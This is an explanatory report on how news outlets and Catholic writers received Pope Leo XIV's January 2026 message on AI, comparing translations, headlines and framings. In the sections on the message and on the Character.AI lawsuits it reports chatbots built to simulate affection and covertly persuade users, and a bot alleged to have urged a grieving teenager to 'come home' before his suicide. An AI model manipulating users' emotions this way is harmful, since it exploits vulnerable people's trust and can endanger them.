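# How the media and Catholic commentators received Pope Leo XIV's 2026 message on AI, "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"

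## What the message says and why the pope wrote it

On 24 January 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message on artificial intelligence (AI) for the Catholic Church's World Communications Day. He wrote it in Italian, and the Vatican released translations with it. News outlets covered the message very differently. Some reported it as a warning about affectionate chatbots, others as a plea to men with "AI girlfriends" or an attack on "AI slop", a disparaging name for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. Catholic writers mostly read it as a statement about what a human being is that also called for education.

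### A yearly day on the media

World Communications Day goes back to the Second Vatican Council, the 1962–65 assembly of the world's Catholic bishops. In *Inter Mirifica* (1963), a decree on the press, film, radio and television, the council called for every diocese to hold a day each year to instruct Catholics in their responsibilities towards the media. It is the only worldwide celebration the council called for, according to the fact sheet *World Communications Day INFO* (2025). The Church first held it on 7 May 1967. Paul VI's *Message of the Holy Father for the World Social Communications Day* (1967) addressed "all men of good will" as well as Catholics, and Leo's message likewise has long stretches that a secular reader could take for a policy paper.

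Each year the Vatican announces the day's theme on 29 September, the feast of the archangels Michael, Gabriel and Raphael, patrons of people who work in radio. The pope's message follows on 24 January, the feast of Francis de Sales (1567–1622), a bishop of Geneva whom the Diocese of Kilmore (2018) describes as the patron saint of writers, editors and journalists. The date is also early enough to give bishops' conferences and dioceses time to prepare materials. Most dioceses celebrate the day on the Sunday before Pentecost, which in 2026 fell on 17 May, as Catholic News Service noted in *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026). Reporters therefore get the text almost four months before the celebration and, with no ceremony to describe, have to report on the wording.

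The day had focused on AI before. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, chose "Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart" as its 2024 theme, according to the short guide *World Social Communications Day*.

### How much weight the document carries

Messages like this one rank low among papal documents. EWTN, a Catholic broadcaster, sorts papal documents into seven categories by authority, with encyclicals third and messages last, alongside homilies and speeches. InfoVaticana's *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025) orders the top categories differently but also places messages near the bottom. According to InfoVaticana, messages are not, strictly speaking, acts of the magisterium, the Church's teaching authority, and Catholics owe them respect but do not have to adhere to them as doctrine.

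An encyclical is a teaching letter that the pope sends to all the bishops and through them to all Catholics, and it carries more authority than a message. In *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?*, Adibuah cites the Second Vatican Council's rule that Catholics owe such letters a "religious submission of the mind and will". Four months after the message, Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is also about the human person in the age of AI.

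The ranking alone does not determine how much weight each teaching carries. EWTN points out that a single papal text can contain teachings of unequal weight, and that one sign of a pope's intention is how often he repeats a point. Leo has often repeated his points about AI.

### Why Leo XIV took up the subject

Leo XIV, Robert Francis Prevost from Chicago, is the 267th pope and has been in office since 8 May 2025, according to the Vatican's profile of him (2025). Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name for several reasons, but mainly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (*Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, 2025). He said the Church now faced "another industrial revolution" and developments in AI that challenged "human dignity, justice and labour". *Rerum Novarum*, from 1891, dealt with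 the conditions of the working classes. Crux's *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls it the framework for modern Catholic social teaching.

He also had personal experience of AI. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reported that within weeks of his election, social media filled with deepfakes, or AI-generated videos and images, that imitated him. One showed him praising Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso, in a sermon he never gave. Someone then asked his permission to build an AI pope that would grant private audiences on a website. Leo refused, and in a July 2025 interview he said that such things create "a fake world" in which people no longer know what is true. In the same interview, which Catholic News Service covered in *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025), he predicted a shortage of decent jobs and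 added that the Church is "not against the advances of technology".

The Vatican announced the theme on 29 September 2025. Wooden (2025), in *Pope's communications day theme focuses on using media responsibly*, described Leo as "the object of dozens of 'deepfake' videos". The Vatican's explanation was more general. In *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025), the Dicastery for Communication, the Vatican's media department, wrote that AI tools offer efficiency and reach but cannot replace human empathy, ethics and moral responsibility. The risks it listed included disinformation through simulated voices and faces, bias, invasion of privacy, the weakening of critical thinking, and monopoly control. It wanted schools to teach "Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy", or MAIL. The January message repeated most of this, some of it nearly word for word. Leo also discussed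 people becoming attached to chatbots, which the announcement had not mentioned, and much of the press coverage focused on this.

### The message, passage by passage

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. The model writes a reply by making that prediction over and over, and developers usually train it further to make its replies helpful and agreeable. It can produce "I missed you" because the phrase fits the conversation, whether or not it feels anything. Anthropomorphization means treating a machine as if it had human feelings or thoughts, or designing it to encourage people to do so.

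Leo's text has 29 paragraphs, divided into an opening and three titled parts. The last part, on remedies, takes up nearly half the text. Leo did not number his points, so the numbers here follow the order of the official English translation on the Vatican's website.

The opening is mostly theology.

1. **Face and voice.** Leo starts from two old words for a person. The Greek *prósōpon* means "face", and he derives the Latin *persona* from a verb for sounding, so that it suggests a voice. Both are "sacred", he writes, because God gave them to human beings and became known through the face and voice of Jesus. He cites Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, for the idea that the human face carries a reflection of divine love. Human beings are not made of "predefined biochemical formulas" (the Italian has "biochemical algorithms"), and each has a vocation that shows itself in dealings with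 others. This is the ground for his later objections to imitation: a copied voice is, for him, a copy of the mark of a person.

2. **"Not technological, but anthropological".** AI systems simulate faces and voices, and also knowledge, responsibility, empathy and friendship. In doing so, Leo argues, they interfere with more than information; they reach into human relationships. The challenge is therefore "anthropological", which in Church usage means that it concerns what a human being is. Leo XIV returned to the phrase in May 2026, in *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"*, where he spoke of "an eclipse of the sense of what it means to be human".

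The first titled part, "Do not renounce your ability to think", concerns the mind.

3. **Engagement algorithms.** Social media companies use software that selects posts to keep people reacting, because attention brings in money. Leo writes that these algorithms reward quick emotion and penalize the slower work of understanding, and that they sort people into bubbles of "easy consensus and easy outrage". He calls the evidence abundant but cites none of it. The only footnote in the message is to Gregory of Nyssa.

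4. **AI as "oracle".** Uncritical reliance on AI makes matters worse. Leo describes people who treat it as an all-knowing "friend" and a source of advice on everything. He grants that AI can help with communication tasks. His worry is about the long run, in which people who settle for "artificial statistical compilations" lose some of their ability to think, feel and communicate.

5. **The creative industries.** AI systems increasingly produce texts, music and videos, and Leo fears that much of the human creative industry will give way to the label "Powered by AI". The public would become passive consumers of "unthought thoughts", while the masterpieces of art serve as training material for machines. To surrender one's imagination in this way would be to bury one's talents, an allusion to the parable in Matthew's Gospel. For a pope who chose his name partly with labour in mind, he has little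 to say here about employment: creative work and journalism are the only occupations whose prospects he discusses.

The second part, "To be or to pretend to be", turns to simulation.

6. **Chatbots that simulate a relationship.** Leo begins with the difficulty of telling people from bots online. He then makes two claims about chatbots that run on large language models. They are "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion", because they keep adapting to the individual user. And since they can imitate feelings, they can simulate a relationship, which may be entertaining but is also deceptive, above all for vulnerable people. Chatbots that are excessively "affectionate" and always available can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". The Vatican's *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), the Italian original, has chatbots *made* excessively affectionate, a wording that points more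 clearly to the people who design them.

7. **The "world of mirrors".** The harm goes beyond the individual user. When people replace relationships with others by AI systems that catalogue their thoughts, Leo argues, they surround themselves with reflections of themselves, and they lose the chance to meet someone who is really different. He sees damage to society, culture and politics in this as well as private pain. He does not mention girlfriends, romance or men in particular.

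8. **Bias.** AI models take on the worldview of their builders and the prejudices in their data, and can pass both on to users. Leo blames opaque design and data that represent society poorly, and expects existing inequalities to deepen.

9. **Fabricated realities and inaccuracy.** AI can invent parallel "realities" and take over people's faces and voices. It also makes plain mistakes. Systems that present statistical probability as knowledge offer approximations of the truth at best, and sometimes "outright delusions" (the Italian has "hallucinations", the usual term for an AI system's confident inventions). Leo connects this with a crisis in field reporting: with fewer journalists checking facts on the spot, false claims spread more easily.

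The third part, "A possible alliance", sets out who holds the power and what each group should do.

10. **The "handful of companies".** Behind all this Leo sees a few firms, whose founders had recently been honoured as creators of the "Person of the Year 2025". The allusion is to *Time* magazine, which gave that title to the "Architects of AI" on 11 December 2025, as Catalini (2025) reported in *'Architects of AI' named Time magazine's 2025 person of the year*. TIME for Kids' *TIME Person of the Year* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of Advanced Micro Devices among them. Leo names nobody. His objection is to oligopoly, control by a few, over systems that can steer behaviour and even rewrite history, "including the history of the Church".

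11. **Guide innovation, do not stop it.** The task is "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it", so that people can take up these tools as allies. Such an alliance must rest on responsibility, cooperation and education. Leo proposes no ban and no pause.

12. **Responsibility: platforms and developers.** The heads of online platforms should look beyond profit to the common good, with the same care they have for their own children. From developers of AI models Leo wants transparency about their design principles and moderation systems, so that users can give informed consent.

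13. **Responsibility: lawmakers.** National legislators and supranational regulators must ensure respect for human dignity. "Appropriate regulation", Leo writes, can protect people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots and can limit false or manipulative content. This is his most unusual request, and it takes up half a sentence. He does not say whether he has in mind age limits, design rules or something else.

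14. **Responsibility: the media.** Media companies must not let the chase for a few more seconds of attention override their duty to seek the truth. They should label content that AI has generated or altered and keep it distinct from human work. Leo also wants protection for the authorship and ownership of what journalists and other creators produce.

15. **Cooperation.** No sector can steer AI alone. Leo calls for safeguards and wants the technology industry, legislators, universities, artists, journalists and educators all to take part in building them.

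16. **Education.** Schools at every level should teach media, information and AI literacy, and adult education should carry it to older and marginalized people. Leo is more detailed here than anywhere else in the part on remedies. People should learn to treat AI systems as tools and resist the pull to anthropomorphize them. They should check the sources an AI system gives them against something outside it, and guard their data, faces and voices against fraud, cyberbullying and deepfakes. He also wants them to understand how algorithms choose what they see and how AI companies make their money. The comparison he uses is the industrial revolution, which made basic literacy necessary.

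17. **Closing.** Leo ends where he began: "We need faces and voices to speak for people again." He calls communication the "deepest truth of humanity" and asks that technological innovation serve it.

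## Release day: the Italian original and the competing English translations

The first English reports on the message quote several different translations, and many reports do not use the official English text. The Vatican published the Italian original with a Polish translation on 24 January and seems to have added the official English later. In the meantime, reporters made their own translations or borrowed from each other. Most of the differences are stylistic, but a few change the meaning of what Leo said about chatbots and the companies that build them.

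### Italian and Polish first

The Vatican press office published the message in bulletin number 0064, and two versions of that bulletin are online. The nine-page copy on the website of the diocese of Palermo has the Italian original and a Polish translation. The 21-page copy on the Vatican's own site adds French, English and German. The shorter version seems to have come first, since the press office is far more likely to have added three translations than to have removed them, but this is an inference because both copies have the same date and reference code. It is unclear why Polish was ready before English. The Vatican's web page for the message now offers eleven versions, including two in Chinese.

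The National Catholic Register, an American newspaper that belongs to EWTN, printed the whole message in English as *Pope Leo: Digital Innovation Cannot Be at the Expense of Human Dignity*. In a note at the top, the editor described the text as "the English translation from Polish". Readers therefore got Leo's Italian at two removes, and some phrases suffered on the way:

- Leo's word for the chatbots is *affettuosi*, "affectionate". The Polish translator chose *afektowanymi*, which looks similar but means "mannered" or "unnatural". The Register accurately turned this into "affected", and so warned its readers about chatbots with artificial manners.
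- Leo's "unthought thoughts", meaning thoughts that nobody has had, became "ill-conceived ideas", meaning thoughts that somebody has had badly.
- The title of the last part, "A possible alliance", became "A Possible Covenant", because the Polish *przymierze* can mean either. A few lines further down, the Register translated the same word as "alliance".

The Register also has the phrase "AI model developers and developers", where the Polish has two different nouns. This looks like unedited machine translation, although the editor's note does not identify the translator. In several other places, the Register is closer to the Italian than the official English is, because the Polish translator followed the original closely.

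### When the official English appeared

None of the early reports gives a time for the official English text. The best of several clues is a post from the pope's X account on 24 January, which gave the closing lines of the message in English. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Fears Our Love for AI Will Leave Us Starving* (2026) reproduces the post, which includes the line "We need faces and voices to once again speak the person." The official English has "We need faces and voices to speak for people again." The people who run the account would presumably have copied the official text if it had been ready.

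Other outlets also used English versions other than the official translation. Exaudi, a Catholic news site, published a complete English text on 25 January under the title *World Communications Day* (2026), and its wording differs from the official one throughout. It gives the pope's signature as "LEON", the Spanish and Polish form of his name, so this version too may have been translated from a language other than Italian. Two days later, Blair's (2026) article for the Christian Post, *Pope Leo XIV warns against unchecked use of AI, overly 'affectionate' chatbots*, quoted the same wording as Exaudi. OSV News, an American Catholic agency, used a third version in Guzik's *Pope Leo gives programmatic message on AI*, which was out by 26 January, the date on the Catholic Review's copy.

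The earliest dated trace of the official English is a post from 26 January, *Safeguarding Human Voices and Faces* (2026), by the UISG, an international association of the heads of women's religious orders. The post links to the message in six languages, including English. This is weak evidence, because the UISG could have added the links later, and the post's own summary quotes the closing lines in yet another wording, which suggests that its writer did not have the official text at hand. ACI Africa's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a report from EWTN's news service, quotes the official English throughout. The report is undated, but its photograph is from 25 January, so the present version can't be older than that.

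One sentence in the headline of InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV issues a message for the digital age* (2026), dated 24 January, matches the official English word for word, but this does not establish an earlier date. The sentence, "Safeguarding faces and voices ultimately means safeguarding ourselves", also appears in Guzik's translation, which differs from the official one almost everywhere else. The Italian is simple enough here that two translators could arrive at the same English independently.

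The official English translation most likely appeared after the first reports of 24 January, and probably by 26 January. It is harder to say whether this was unusual. The bulletin for the previous year's message, Francis's *Condividete con mitezza la speranza che sta nei vostri cuori* (2025), lists seven translations, including English, but the surviving copy may also be a later version.

### Where the wordings differ

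CNN's report, Lamb's *Pope Leo warns of 'overly affectionate' AI chatbots*, has its own wording, as does the body of the Catholic News Service article. The summary at the top of the Catholic News Service article follows the official English, in which surrendering our imagination to machines "would mean" burying our talents, but the body has "means", as in the Italian. An editor probably added the summary once the official English was available.

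The table compares the phrases where the choice of translation makes the most difference.

| Italian original | Official English | Other English versions |
|---|---|---|
| chatbots "resi eccessivamente 'affettuosi'" (made excessively affectionate) | chatbots "are excessively 'affectionate'" | "made overly 'affectionate'" (Lamb); "made excessively 'affected'" (Register); "Overly 'affectionate' chatbots" (Exaudi) |
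| "IA addestrate a catalogare i nostri pensieri" (AIs trained to catalogue our thoughts) | "AI systems that catalog our thoughts" | "trained to catalog our thoughts" (Register); "trained to categorize our thoughts" (Exaudi) |
| of developers, "è chiesta trasparenza" (transparency is asked) | developers "are invited to practice transparency" | "are called to transparency" (Guzik); "are required to be transparent" (Register) |
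| "vere e proprie 'allucinazioni'" (real "hallucinations") | "outright delusions" | "real 'hallucinations'" (Register); "outright illusions" (Exaudi) |
| "algoritmi biochimici, definiti in anticipo" (biochemical algorithms, defined in advance) | "predefined biochemical formulas" | "biochemical algorithms, defined in advance" (Guzik); "predefined biochemical algorithms" (Register, Exaudi) |
| products "senza paternità" (without authorship) | "without ownership" | "without authorship" (Catholic News Service, Guzik); "devoid of authorship" (Register) |

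The difference in the sentence about affectionate chatbots matters most, because so much of the coverage was about that sentence. The official English omits the idea that somebody *made* the chatbots too affectionate, which turns a claim about some products into a claim about all of them.

The grammar of the Italian probably explains the change. Leo's sentence begins with "Because" and has no main clause. It gives the reason for the previous sentence's claim that imitated feelings deceive vulnerable people. English editors tend to dislike such fragments, and the official translator seems to have repaired this one by turning its first half into a full clause ("Because chatbots are..."), which needed a verb. Lamb and the Italian Catholic news agency AgenSIR, in its English report, both left the fragment as it was and kept "made". The official French has the equivalent, *rendus*. The official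 German drops the idea of making but still refers only to chatbots "that are" excessively loving.

If companies make chatbots too affectionate, they can make them less so, and legislators can regulate it. This reading fits Leo's later request for regulation and his hope that AI can become an ally. It is hard to see what a company could change if chatbots are excessively affectionate by nature. The official sentence is also easier to refute, since many customer-service bots show no affection at all.

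The versions differ in a similar way in the passage on the "world of mirrors". In the Italian, developers have trained the AI to catalogue our thoughts and so build this world around us, whereas in the official English the systems catalogue our thoughts and the mirrors are a by-product. The official English also misuses "substitute" when it describes people who "substitute relationships with others for AI systems". In standard usage this means replacing AI systems with relationships, but the context makes clear that the reverse is intended.

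In the next sentence, the official English also shifts responsibility away from users. Leo writes that we *let ourselves* be robbed of the chance to meet other people (*ci lasciamo derubare*), but the translation has "we are thus robbed". These changes look like ordinary smoothing. There is no sign that anyone meant to protect the AI companies, and the same translation keeps Leo's complaint about oligopoly at full strength. Still, someone who reads only the official English will find less about what designers and users do.

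The official translations differ in how firmly Leo asks developers to be transparent. The Italian original uses the same verb, *è chiesta* ("is asked"), for developers and lawmakers. In the official English, developers "are invited" to be transparent, which is easier to decline, while responsibility is "required" of legislators. The official German is much firmer with developers and uses *gefordert* ("demanded"). The Italian is the better guide to how hard Leo presses the industry. Its wording is firmer than an invitation but does not amount to a legal demand.

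The other differences in the table matter less. "Delusions" loses the reference to the technical term "hallucinations", which Leo puts in quotation marks, and normally means a person's false beliefs, but the criticism of inaccurate systems remains. Replacing "algorithms" with "formulas" loses the connection to Leo's criticism of social media algorithms a few paragraphs later. The Catholic Review ran the OSV News report under the headline *We are not created for algorithms, but human encounter* (2026), which would have made less sense with "formulas". "Without ownership" misses Leo's complaint that AI-generated products have no author, since such products usually do have owners.

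The unofficial versions also have faults, one of which affects the argument. Leo writes that digital technology may alter the pillars of civilization if we fail in "this safeguarding", meaning the duty he has just described to protect faces and voices. Exaudi translates this condition as "when not properly managed", which turns a moral duty into a question of good administration. The sentence is the first one Blair quotes from the message.

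The official French and German translations also contain errors. The French title of the first part is about not giving up one's *convictions*, where Leo wrote about one's thinking. The German version includes the paragraph on cooperation twice, in slightly different wordings, perhaps because someone left an earlier draft in the file.

### The Vatican News summary and its headline

Many Catholic organizations relied on a summary by Vatican News, the Vatican's online news service. A copy on a Catholic teachers' blog shows that Vatican News had published it by 24 January. The summary paraphrases the whole message without quoting it directly, perhaps because its author had no official English translation to quote. Independent Catholic News, a British site that reprinted the summary, directed readers to the Italian text for the full message.

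A later version of the summary, on the website of the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales (CBCEW), has six quotations from the official English translation. It also changes "Safeguarding faces and voices" in the paraphrase to the official wording, "Preserving human faces and voices". These changes support the view that the official translation came after the original summary.

In both versions, the summary describes the message more mildly than CNN's report did. It mentions that chatbots can shape "emotional responses and personal interactions", but leaves out the affectionate chatbots and the proposal to regulate emotional attachment to them. It also omits the "handful of companies" and the reference to the Person of the Year.

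The headline was "Pope Leo: Technology must serve the human person, not replace it". No such sentence appears in the Italian or the official English, although the pope's name and the colon make it look like a quotation. The nearest passages are Leo XIV's call for "wise use of the powerful tools at our service" and the last lines, where he wants innovation oriented towards communication. The word "replaced" occurs only once in the official English, about the creative industries. The headline is closer to the theme announcement of September 2025, in which the Dicastery for Communication wrote that tools "cannot replace" certain human capacities and that machines should "serve as tools". The headline writer may have had that text in mind.

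The headline is a fair but bland summary of Leo's position. The Vatican's Italian headline was more faithful to the text. It called for AI to be an "ally" and not an "oracle", both Leo's own words, and for the new technologies to be governed, not stopped. The French headline called the message a manifesto for a human revival, and the Spanish one gave only the day and its theme.

English-language outlets repeated the invented sentence. On 26 January, the Catholic organization Mercy World reprinted the summary as *Technology must serve the human person, not replace it* (2026) and moved the pope's name to the end, after a dash, as if attributing a quotation. Some later coverage treated the line as Leo's own words.

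## The first news reports: emotional attachment, independent thought or a programme for AI

The three main English-language reports, published between 24 and 27 January, each led with a different theme: CNN with people's emotional attachment to chatbots, Catholic News Service with the need to keep thinking for oneself, and OSV News with the pope's programme for AI. They also quoted different passages and used different translations. Two of the three added the story of a bereaved mother, whom the message does not mention.

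### What each report led with

CNN's headline was "Pope Leo warns of 'overly affectionate' AI chatbots". Lamb begins with the chatbot that becomes "an emotional crutch", then reports that Leo wants regulation to keep people from bonding with their "AI companions", meaning chatbots that serve as friends, partners or confidants. Both phrases are Lamb's own. About 150 of the report's 440 words deal with attachment to chatbots. The rest covers subjects the headline leaves out, including the labelling of AI content, journalists' rights in their work and the "handful of companies" behind AI. Lamb doesn't mention girlfriends or romance, which other outlets put in their headlines, or the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, which Business Insider tied to the pope's warning.

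Carol Glatz's report for Catholic News Service opens by listing things that technology must not "obscure, exploit or suppress", among them human voices, creativity and critical thinking. It then covers social media algorithms and the "naively uncritical" use of AI as an all-knowing friend. Affectionate chatbots first appear in the nineteenth paragraph, as "another danger", partly because the second half of the report follows the order of Leo's text. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) carried the same report on 27 January.

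Guzik, writing for OSV News, called the message "programmatic", meaning that it sets out an agenda, and compared it to Leo XIII's response to the industrial revolution. She supported this with two of the pope's earlier statements. In June 2025 he told a conference in Rome that he was concerned about what AI might do to children's "intellectual and neurological development". In November he wrote to the Builders AI Forum, another conference in Rome, that its work could not be confined to "research labs or investment portfolios".

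Guzik also reads the message as a challenge to "AI moguls and Silicon Valley". Leo uses neither term, but he does criticize the companies, and he addresses the sentence she quotes, about looking beyond profit, to the heads of online platforms. "Programmatic" fairly describes the last part of the message, which gives tasks to almost everyone from developers to schools. The word fits less well if a programme needs detail, because Leo rarely explains how to carry them out.

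The three reports also differ in what they leave out:

| | CNN | Catholic News Service | OSV News |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Affectionate" chatbots | Headline, opening and a full quotation | One paraphrase | Absent |
| Regulation against emotional attachment | Opening and a full quotation | Absent | Full quotation |
| The pope's meeting with Megan Garcia | Included | Absent | Included |
| "Handful of companies" | Included | Included | Included |
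| *Time*'s "Person of the Year" | Included | Absent | Included |
| AI literacy | Absent | Included | Included |

Reports in or from other languages mostly framed the message more broadly. The Spanish outlet InfoVaticana opened its 24 January report with the dignity of the person and the possibility of "an authentic encounter". *What does the Pope propose in the face of the risks* (Otamendi, 2026), published two days later in the Spanish magazine Omnes, presents the message as a global alert and a proposal for an alliance. Otamendi writes that the message could be covered in three paragraphs, but that this would be "a fraud" given its scope, and lists twelve ideas instead.

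Clerical Whispers' *Risks of AI* (2026), a blog post of 25 January, leads with digital literacy and says the pope "breaks a lance for quality journalism". The idiom suggests that the post was translated from another European language. The post's emphasis on journalism suits a message for a day on the media, but none of the three main English reports shared it.

One Italian report was closer to CNN's. Ciacci (2026) wrote it for a Catholic daily under the headline *Leone XIV mette in guardia sull'IA che erode l'amore autentico* ("Leo XIV warns about AI that erodes authentic love"). He also complained of "techno-plutocrats", a harsher term than any in the message, who care more about their own wealth than about building a community. He may have worked from English, since he links to Vatican News's English page and begins the title of the message with *Preservare*, where Leo's Italian has *Custodire*.

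### Megan Garcia and the Character.AI lawsuits

Megan Garcia is a mother from Florida whose son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent months talking to bots on Character.AI, an app that lets users create their own characters or chat with existing ones, many modelled on celebrities or fictional figures. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had by then rehired both founders.

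According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that Character.AI had no proper safeguards against the kind of relationship her son formed with a chatbot, that this relationship made him withdraw from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. According to court documents, the bot encouraged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. Reuters reported in *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) that the bot imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*.

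Other families then filed similar suits against Character.AI. Some said its bots had exposed their children to sexual material, and others said the bots had encouraged self-harm or violence. OpenAI also faced lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in young people's suicides. In autumn 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its bots. Guzik writes that the company barred minors "from its platform", but they could still use it to make one-off stories and videos.

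Leo met Garcia in November 2025, around the time of a conference on the dignity of children in the age of AI. She had told the broadcaster Rome Reports that during the conclave she prayed for a pope who would see the Church's mission as "threatened by unregulated AI". Neither Lamb nor Guzik offers evidence that the meeting influenced the message's passage on chatbots, although the timing fits, since the theme announcement two months earlier had not mentioned emotional attachment. Leo could also have read about the issue in many other places by then.

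The case returned to the news just before the message came out, when a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the defendants had agreed to settle Garcia's suit. They also settled four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public. The federal court in Florida dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. About a week later, Character.AI and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement on youth safety.

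The pope's message followed on 24 January. American reporters could therefore connect its warning about affectionate chatbots to a story their readers already knew, with a named victim and a legal dispute that had just ended. The theme of human faces and voices had no such link to current events.

Because the case was settled, no trial established whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Lamb writes only that the boy took his own life "after engaging with" a chatbot, while Guzik writes that the chatbot "groomed him into suicide", presenting the central allegation as fact.

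Character.AI later filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises its debts. It filed on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) notes that the company also competed with much larger rivals such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

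The sale of the company led to a new dispute over users' conversations. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reported that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had asked the court to protect users' data. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Leo had warned about AI systems that "catalog our thoughts", but he was concerned with their effect on relationships, not with the sale of the data.

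On 2 December the company named the winning bidder for the app as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm less than a month old and backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration and said that no accounts of under-18s would be transferred. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

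The sales still need the court's approval, and the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, so people with claims against Character.AI would normally have to seek payment from the bankrupt company, not the buyer. This matters because the January settlements did not end the company's legal troubles. It still faces private lawsuits and investigations by American states and foreign regulators, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

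### How much of the message is about affectionate chatbots?

There is a good case for CNN's choice. Emotional attachment to chatbots is one of only two problems that Leo wants regulation to address, and he names it first. It is also one of the few new points in the message, and reporters look for news.

The passage is also close to the centre of Leo XIV's argument. A chatbot that simulates affection is his clearest example of his opening claim about AI and human relationships.

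The argument against this reading is that the passage on chatbots is short. The official English text has about 2,060 words, not counting the title, headings, greeting, date and footnote. The first four rows of the table use increasingly broad definitions of the chatbot material, each including the row above it. The last three rows cover other subjects for comparison.

| Part of the message | Words | Share |
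|---|---|---|
| The sentence on "affectionate" chatbots | 30 | 1.5% |
| With the two sentences before it, on simulated relationships | 65 | 3% |
| With the sentence on regulation | 97 | 5% |
| With the paragraph on the "world of mirrors" | 196 | 10% |
| The part on thinking, including social media and creative work | about 340 | 17% |
| The three paragraphs on education and AI literacy | about 340 | 17% |
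| The paragraphs on the "handful of companies", platforms and developers | about 170 | 8% |

The best single figure is probably 5% of the message, which includes everything Leo says directly about emotional attachment to chatbots. Whether to count the "world of mirrors" paragraph is a matter of judgement, because it is about replacing people with AI systems more generally. Adding his remarks on covert persuasion and on AI as an all-knowing "friend" brings the total to only about 13%. In Lamb's report, attachment to chatbots takes up about a third of the words.

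Length is a crude measure of importance, and OSV News does badly by it too, since the passages that challenge the technology companies make up only 8% of the text. A news report also doesn't have to give each topic the same share of space as the document does. CNN's headline accurately reports one thing the pope said, and he cared enough about it to ask for laws on it.

The bigger problem with Lamb's report is that it omits education, although Leo calls AI literacy "increasingly urgent" and spends more than three times as many words on it as on emotional attachment. Readers would think Leo's remedy was mainly regulation. The Catholic News Service report is closer to the message in how much space it gives each topic, but it omits everything the pope asked of lawmakers.

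## How the message became a warning about AI girlfriends

CNN led with emotional attachment to chatbots, and several popular outlets narrowed this to romance and then to men. The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, ran a headline in which the pope pleads with "young men" about "fake online girlfriends", but nothing it quotes from him is about either. The official English text does not mention girlfriends, boyfriends or romance. It uses "man and woman" once, in a sentence about the creation, and "young people" once, in a sentence about education.

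### From the Daily Mail to OutKick

The Daily Mail also printed "Technology must serve the human person, not replace it" as Leo's own words, but it was a Vatican News headline. OutKick, an American sports and commentary site, printed the same false quotation in *The Pope Says You Should Stop Talking To Your AI Girlfriend*, which cites the Daily Mail.

The longest quotation in the OutKick article is genuine but shortened. It comes from the passage on the "world of mirrors", but OutKick omits the reference to mirrors and joins what remains into a single sentence. Under a headline about girlfriends, that sentence reads like dating advice. So does the next line, about "embracing others", which in the message means accepting people who are different from us.

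The false quotation also changes meaning in the OutKick article. Vatican News used the sentence to sum up Leo's view of technology in general. In OutKick it directly follows a mention of "overly-affectionate chatbots", so it seems to be about replacing a human partner.

OutKick then presents the document as a speech the pope gave "at the 60th World Day of Social Communications", which was still almost four months away. It also imagines him preparing his remarks while getting ready for a fantasy baseball draft. The baseball detail and the closing hope that people "might start dating the old-fashioned way" are plainly the writer's own. The headline is more misleading because it attributes to the pope an instruction he never gave.

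### Where the "men" came from

Dunya News, a Pakistani broadcaster, presented the message even more directly as a warning to men. Its article, *Pope Leo warns men to stop talking with AI chatbot girlfriends*, opens by repeating the claim in its headline, then quotes the official English translation of the message at length. None of the quotations mentions men or girlfriends.

The headline adds that the men will otherwise face "painful consequences". Leo uses those words to describe what "technology that exploits our need for relationships" can do to people, whereas Dunya News makes them a threat to men who misbehave. The article also places a sentence about social media algorithms directly after the passage about the world of mirrors, although the two are several paragraphs apart in the message.

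IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Warns AI Lovers Will 'Invade And Occupy' Human Intimacy* calls the chatbots "AI lovers" and "cyber partners". The article doesn't single out men, but it introduces genuine quotations with these terms, so Leo seems to be talking about lovers throughout. The headline also makes him sound more certain than he was by using "will", when he wrote that chatbots "can" come to shape our emotions and so invade our intimacy.

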